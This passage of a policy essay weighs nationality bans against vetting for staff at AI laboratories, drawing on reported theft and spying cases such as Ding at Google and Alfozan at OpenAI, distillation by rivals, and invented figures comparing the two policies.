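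AI agents can already work with little human guidance where success is easy to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults, such as deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not improve the results. However, *rTaste* (2026) cites an assessment by the evaluation group METR that found no evidence that any of four frontier laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

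This evidence suggests that AI now replaces people who run and tune experiments more readily than people who choose which problem to work on or notice that an apparently good result is false. If AI agents cut the staff needed for a project in the hypothetical laboratory from 1,000 to 100, the 365 citizens cleared after a year would be more than enough, and the shortage of people would no longer be an argument against excluding foreigners.

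However, the 100 would not be a random selection. Suppose that the laboratory's progress now depends mainly on the judgement of ten people. If non-citizens are as common among them as in the rest of the staff, about five of the ten are foreign, and the chance that all ten are American is roughly one in a thousand. A citizens-only project would have to replace those five with the next-best Americans, whose mistakes would waste a lot of work because every agent would be following their plans.

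Jaffe and Sherburn treat skill as a multiplier on computing power, so a researcher with twice the skill gets the same result in half the computing time. If an American replacement needs 20 percent more computing to reach each result, a project would have to spend $12 billion on computing to get what the better researcher would have got from $10 billion. No salary saving would make up for that. But the next-best American may be just as good, since the field is large and reputations are an unreliable guide to who is responsible for a success.

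Ideas that change how everyone trains models have so far come mostly from people, and sometimes from very few people pursuing a few lines of work. In October 2024, for example, a new training technique called Muon cut the time needed to train a small language model in a public contest by 21 percent, according to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*. A project can recover from losing hundreds of competent engineers, but if it turns away the person who would have developed the next Muon, the loss may go unnoticed for years.

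Automation also changes the security risks. A person who directs thousands of agents sees much more of the research plan than an engineer who looks after one part of the code. A single spy, American or foreign, could therefore take more, and it would be harder to divide the work so that nobody knew all of it. But a group of ten is small enough to investigate thoroughly and continually, which would be impractical for every engineer in the industry.

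Citizenship law also has a fast track for up to five people a year who make extraordinary contributions to national security. That is far too few for the 500 non-citizens in the hypothetical laboratory, but it might just be enough for the five whom the project could not replace, if officials could identify them and all five wanted to become Americans.

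## Would a nationality rule have stopped the known leaks from AI companies?

Supporters of exclusion and supporters of vetting both cite real thefts, but few cases are public, and only one of the main cases at an AI company has reached a verdict. A jury convicted a Chinese engineer of stealing from Google, and the judge later set aside the counts that accused him of doing it for China's government. A ban on all non-citizens would have kept out that engineer and the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, but it would not have stopped hackers, or rivals who copy a model by asking it questions.

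### Google's files and a start-up in China

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. In March 2024 prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies (Justice Department, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*). He had taken more than 2,000 pages about the chips and supercomputers Google uses for AI.

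According to the 2024 indictment, Ding began copying in May 2022. He pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which got them past the company's checks. A colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. Google uncovered most of the copying in December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing.

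That start-up, Zhisuan, proposed to train large AI models. Business Today (2026) reported that prosecutors said Zhisuan's documents showed plans to reproduce and improve Google's computing platform for China's needs, and that Ding had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

In January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria found that the evidence did not establish this and set aside the espionage counts, but the theft convictions stand. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised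 release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

The courts have established that Ding stole the files for his own business. Google lost the same files whatever his motive, but the motive matters to the argument about nationality because supporters of a ban worry most that China will coerce its citizens, and nobody has shown that anyone coerced Ding. His ties to China may have helped him in another way. He had investors to approach there and a government programme to apply to, which would have been harder to arrange for an engineer with the same files but no such ties.

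### A recorder behind a television

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer at OpenAI, looks more like spying, but prosecutors have proved none of it so far. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked at Meta and lived in the United States for more than a decade. He was also a part-time partner in a venture capital fund that promotes technology in the Middle East, Dwoskin and colleagues reported. According to Kanchwala's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, he joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked as an engineer on a product team.

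Prosecutors say Alfozan plugged a recorder into the back of a television in a conference room he had no authority to enter. The device was covered in toilet paper, according to The National's *OpenAI says Saudi citizen arrested over hidden recording device in office* (2026). Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials. Surveillance video from 5 October shows a man prosecutors identify as Alfozan looking behind the television. OpenAI said it had identified him and called in the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. The company has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data.

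ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes the prosecutors' request to keep Alfozan in jail, which contains most of the public evidence of a Saudi connection. A member of the Saudi royal family exchanged messages with Alfozan throughout 2025 and 2026 and wanted him to join an AI initiative in the kingdom. Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. After his arrest, a Saudi military official allegedly booked and paid for his family's flight out of the country. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles also offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount.

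This is good evidence that influential Saudis wanted to hire Alfozan and that the Saudi government wanted him out of jail, but weaker evidence that anybody asked him to record meetings. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had first ordered him held as a flight risk, released him on a $1 million bond on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody, and a judge was due to hear them on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

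Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on his computer and are still investigating what he meant to do with them. If he made secret recordings, he could have intended them for the Saudi state, a future employer or himself.

### Secrets for an American competitor

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned to join OpenAI. xAI alleged that he had copied confidential files about Grok, its chatbot, shortly before leaving. It said it had discovered this during a routine review of its security logs. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI but did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

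The alleged beneficiary is another American company, and xAI's suit does not depend on Li's citizenship. Engineers often move between American laboratories, and any of them could be tempted to take files with them. The loss could cost xAI as much as a theft by a Chinese company would, but it matters much less to the US government because the secrets would stay in an American laboratory unless someone stole them again.

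Prosecutors have also charged three engineers in San Jose with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and with moving confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran (Justice Department, *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*). The Iranian destination makes the allegation serious but does not by itself establish that the Iranian state was involved.

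A stronger case comes from outside the AI companies. Chenguang Gong, an engineer at a research company near Los Angeles, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets after transferring more than 3,600 files. The stolen technology included systems for detecting the launch of nuclear missiles, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, the Justice Department announced. Gong is a citizen of both the United States and China, so a rule against non-citizens would have applied to him only if it also covered dual citizens.

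### What each rule would have done

| Rule | Ding | Alfozan, if guilty | Li, if liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export licensing | Probably not | No, because he had a green card | Probably not |
| Ban on rival states' citizens | Yes | No | Only if he was one |
| Ban on all non-citizens | Yes | Yes, if it covered permanent residents | Only if he was one |
| Graded vetting | Perhaps, through checks after hiring | Perhaps | Perhaps, through monitoring of his downloads |

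Deemed-export rules do badly at preventing leaks like these because they restrict which technology a person may see, and these men mostly had legitimate access to what they allegedly took. The Justice Department calls Ding a Chinese national, which leaves open whether he had a green card. If he did, he was a U.S. person and Google needed no export licence to share its technology with him. Even if he didn't, several of the best-known chip controls do not cover deemed exports.

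Ding's is the clearest case in which a ban on citizens of rival states would have worked. Supporters can fairly say that it would have worked in 2019, before he had done anything an investigator could find. But such a ban would not have covered Alfozan, and even a ban on all non-citizens would have stopped applying to him when he became a citizen.

A background check at hiring would probably have missed Ding too, since he began copying almost three years after he joined. Rules on second jobs and foreign travel had a better chance of catching him, because he was running a company in China while Google thought he was working in California. But he was willing to deceive Google and had a colleague's help, so a form asking about outside work might not have caught him.

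Alfozan would have been hard to catch with a grading scheme. An engineer on a product team would probably have held one of the lower grades, and the SL5 draft, the proposed standard for laboratory security, does not require staff at the lowest grades to report foreign contacts. If he had filled out a disclosure form honestly, he would have listed his venture fund but not a plan to record executives. A locked conference room and regular searches for hidden devices would have protected the executives better than any inquiry into his contacts, and would have worked equally well against an American.

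### Approaches from outside

Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, published on 2 December 2026, which found that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively. The investigation drew on court papers and over 20 interviews with security specialists, company staff and people who used to work in law enforcement. The threat came from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China.

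A Google AI engineer told the newspaper that a woman had approached him at a gym in New York, claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account. A member of the security team estimated that suspected attempts to recruit staff through romance had nearly doubled in a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all advised staff this year on precautions ranging from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars.

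If the woman was a spy, she was looking for an employee who already had access, and she evidently thought a man who grew up in small-town California was worth pursuing. Banning foreign staff would leave people like him as the only targets.

The danger extends to a company's leaders. Three House committee chairmen described an executive at the technology firm Megaspeed as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset after her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became public. China's foreign ministry called the allegation unsubstantiated, and Huang told the committees that he did not believe she was a spy. She did not work for Nvidia, so a nationality rule for its staff would not have covered her, whether or not the allegation is true.

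Witnesses at the House Intelligence Committee's hearing in July 2026 put more weight on spies inside companies. H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued that counterterrorism work after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and other researchers in American firms, DiMolfetta reported. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to change how investigators detect human spying. Both points support spending more on counterintelligence, but they don't settle whether a company should refuse to hire Chinese engineers, because the witnesses DiMolfetta quotes did not estimate how many of those engineers were spies.

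### Theft without an employee

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the same committee that laboratories face at least three main threats: hacking, insiders, and distillation, in which a rival trains its model on another model's answers. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* recommends checks on insiders that cover privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, but not citizenship. Feith nonetheless takes the Chinese threat very seriously. He cites Ding's conviction for economic espionage, which no longer stands.

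Distillation is the best-documented of the three. In April 2026 the White House said that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running deliberate campaigns to distill American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused China of distillation. A company distilling a model needs paid accounts and time, but no one inside the company that made the model. Lohn told a congressional commission that it was not certain whether existing American law prohibits distillation.

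The answers can teach a rival's model to imitate abilities that customers can already use, but they do not contain the weights or the research plan, and they reveal little about a model that is not yet on sale. Lohn pointed out that while Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model, China could find out what the model could do only by stealing it. An employee with access or a hacker would be more useful for that.

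The usual reason for fearing employees more than hackers is that employees can leave with know-how that nobody has written down. Lohn argues that companies are now writing it down, because AI agents need instructions and records of past work to do their jobs. As laboratories store more of their experience for these agents, a good hacker can copy more of it from thousands of kilometres away. This weakens one of the better arguments for concentrating on staff, though the right engineer can still explain why a method failed faster than someone could work it out from stolen files.

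In March 2026, source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became public by accident. Chinese developers could read it as easily as anyone else, and Lohn assumes they noticed a feature designed to spoil models trained on Anthropic's outputs.

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much China has gained by each route. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told another House committee in June 2026 that China's campaign combined hacking, human spying and academic collaboration, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. If those methods support one another, blocking one may prevent more theft than that method accounts for on its own. But a state that loses its insiders may hack more instead, which would reduce the benefit.

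### Ten insiders among 5,000 people

Invented figures can show how a ban compares with vetting. Suppose a laboratory employs 2,000 foreign nationals and 3,000 citizens. Ten employees will steal or leak something, and seven of them are foreign. A foreign employee is therefore three and a half times as likely as a citizen to be an insider who steals or leaks, which is a generous assumption for supporters of a ban.

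A ban on foreigners removes seven insiders and 1,993 innocent people. Three insiders remain if the 2,000 posts stay empty. If the laboratory fills the posts with citizens who are no more honest than its current ones, about two of the new hires will be insiders, bringing the total to about five.

Suppose the laboratory vets everybody, and its vetting catches 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. The laboratory would find eight of the ten insiders and flag about 250 innocent people.

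| Policy | Insiders removed or flagged | Innocent people removed or flagged | Insiders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, posts left empty | 7 | 1,993 | 3 |
| Ban, posts filled with citizens | 7 | 1,993 | 5 |
| Vetting of all staff | 8 | About 250 | 2 |
| Ban, posts filled, then vetting | 11 | About 2,240 | 1 |

On these figures, vetting works better than the ban because it misses fewer insiders and affects about an eighth as many innocent people. Being foreign is a poor test even when foreigners are riskier, since 1,993 of the 2,000 people it identifies have done nothing wrong. A flag from the vetting team does not prove that someone is an insider either, because only about one in 32 flagged people is. A laboratory that dismissed everyone it flagged would unjustly dismiss 250 innocent people.

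It could check those 258 people again and act only against those who failed twice. If the second check were as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 12 innocent people would fail both. Only six or seven of the ten insiders would also fail both, leaving three or four in place, more than would remain under the ban if the posts were left empty. Requiring two failures is fairer to innocent staff but less secure, and supporters of vetting should admit that.

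Supporters of exclusion can also reply that a laboratory could combine a ban with vetting. In the table, adding the ban cuts the remaining insiders from two to one, but 1,993 innocent people lose their jobs. Whether that is justified depends on how much damage one leak would do and how many of the dismissed people would go to work for a rival.

A ban on only citizens of rival states would remove fewer innocent people for each insider than a ban on all foreigners. If 500 of the foreign staff are citizens of rival states and five of the insiders are among them, the narrower ban removes 495 innocent people, or 99 for each insider, compared with about 285 for the broader ban. Vetting affects fewer still, about 31 innocent people for each insider it finds.

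The weak point in this comparison is the assumption that vetting catches 80 percent of insiders. No AI laboratory has published how many its vetting catches, and the real figure against a trained spy could be much lower. If vetting caught only three insiders in ten, it would leave more in place than a ban would, even if the laboratory refilled every post. The two policies would leave the same number of insiders if vetting caught 50 percent and the laboratory refilled the posts, or if vetting caught 70 percent and the laboratory left them empty.

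The example also treats all insiders as equally dangerous. Graded access limits what the two undetected insiders can reach, and it would do the same for the insiders who remain after a ban.

### Whom investigators watch

The ratio of seven foreign insiders to three American ones is also invented, and the real ratio can't be estimated from the known cases. They include only people who were caught, and who gets caught depends partly on whom investigators watch.

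Suppose two laboratories of the same size as before employ 4,000 foreigners and 6,000 Americans between them, and two in every thousand of each group are thieves. That makes eight foreign thieves and twelve American ones. Investigators watch the foreigners closely and catch six, but watch the Americans less closely and catch three. The press then reports six foreign thieves and three American ones, so foreign staff appear three times as dangerous per head, although the two groups are equally honest. If officials respond by watching foreigners even more closely, next year's figures will make foreign staff look worse still.

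Decisions made after a theft is discovered can add to the distortion. A company that catches an engineer taking files to another American laboratory may sue, settle or say nothing. If the files are going to China, prosecutors have more reason to take an interest. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments set up in 2023 to fight technology theft, had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024, according to the *New York Times* investigation. The Trump administration later disbanded the force, so a drop in prosecutions after that would be weak evidence that thefts had fallen.

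The same investigation estimated that romantic approaches to Google staff had nearly doubled. Spies may be trying harder, or staff who have read the new warnings may be reporting encounters they would once have ignored. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which covers contractors and universities with security clearances, counted about 2,900 attempts by foreign entities to get sensitive information in fiscal 2025, up from just over 2,700 in its previous report. Yet the number of suspicious contacts reported to it fell by almost a third. Finding more cases in fewer reports could mean more spying, better reports or a change in what officials chose to pursue.

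Detection bias can also make foreign spying look rarer than it is. Ding exposed himself by promoting his company in Beijing, and a professional agent would be more careful. A trained spy who memorises a method and passes it on in conversation may never be counted, while a careless American who downloads the wrong folder is. The small number of proven cases therefore does not show that states have few people inside the laboratories. Nor does Ding's nationality show that Chinese engineers are unusually dishonest.

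xAI says it found Li through a routine review of security logs, and a check of that kind comes closer to an unbiased count if a company applies it to everybody. Laboratories could report how many people such checks catch, by citizenship and by seriousness, along with how many citizens and foreign nationals they employ. The totals would still miss whatever people carry out in their heads, but they would allow the first real comparison of how often each group steals.
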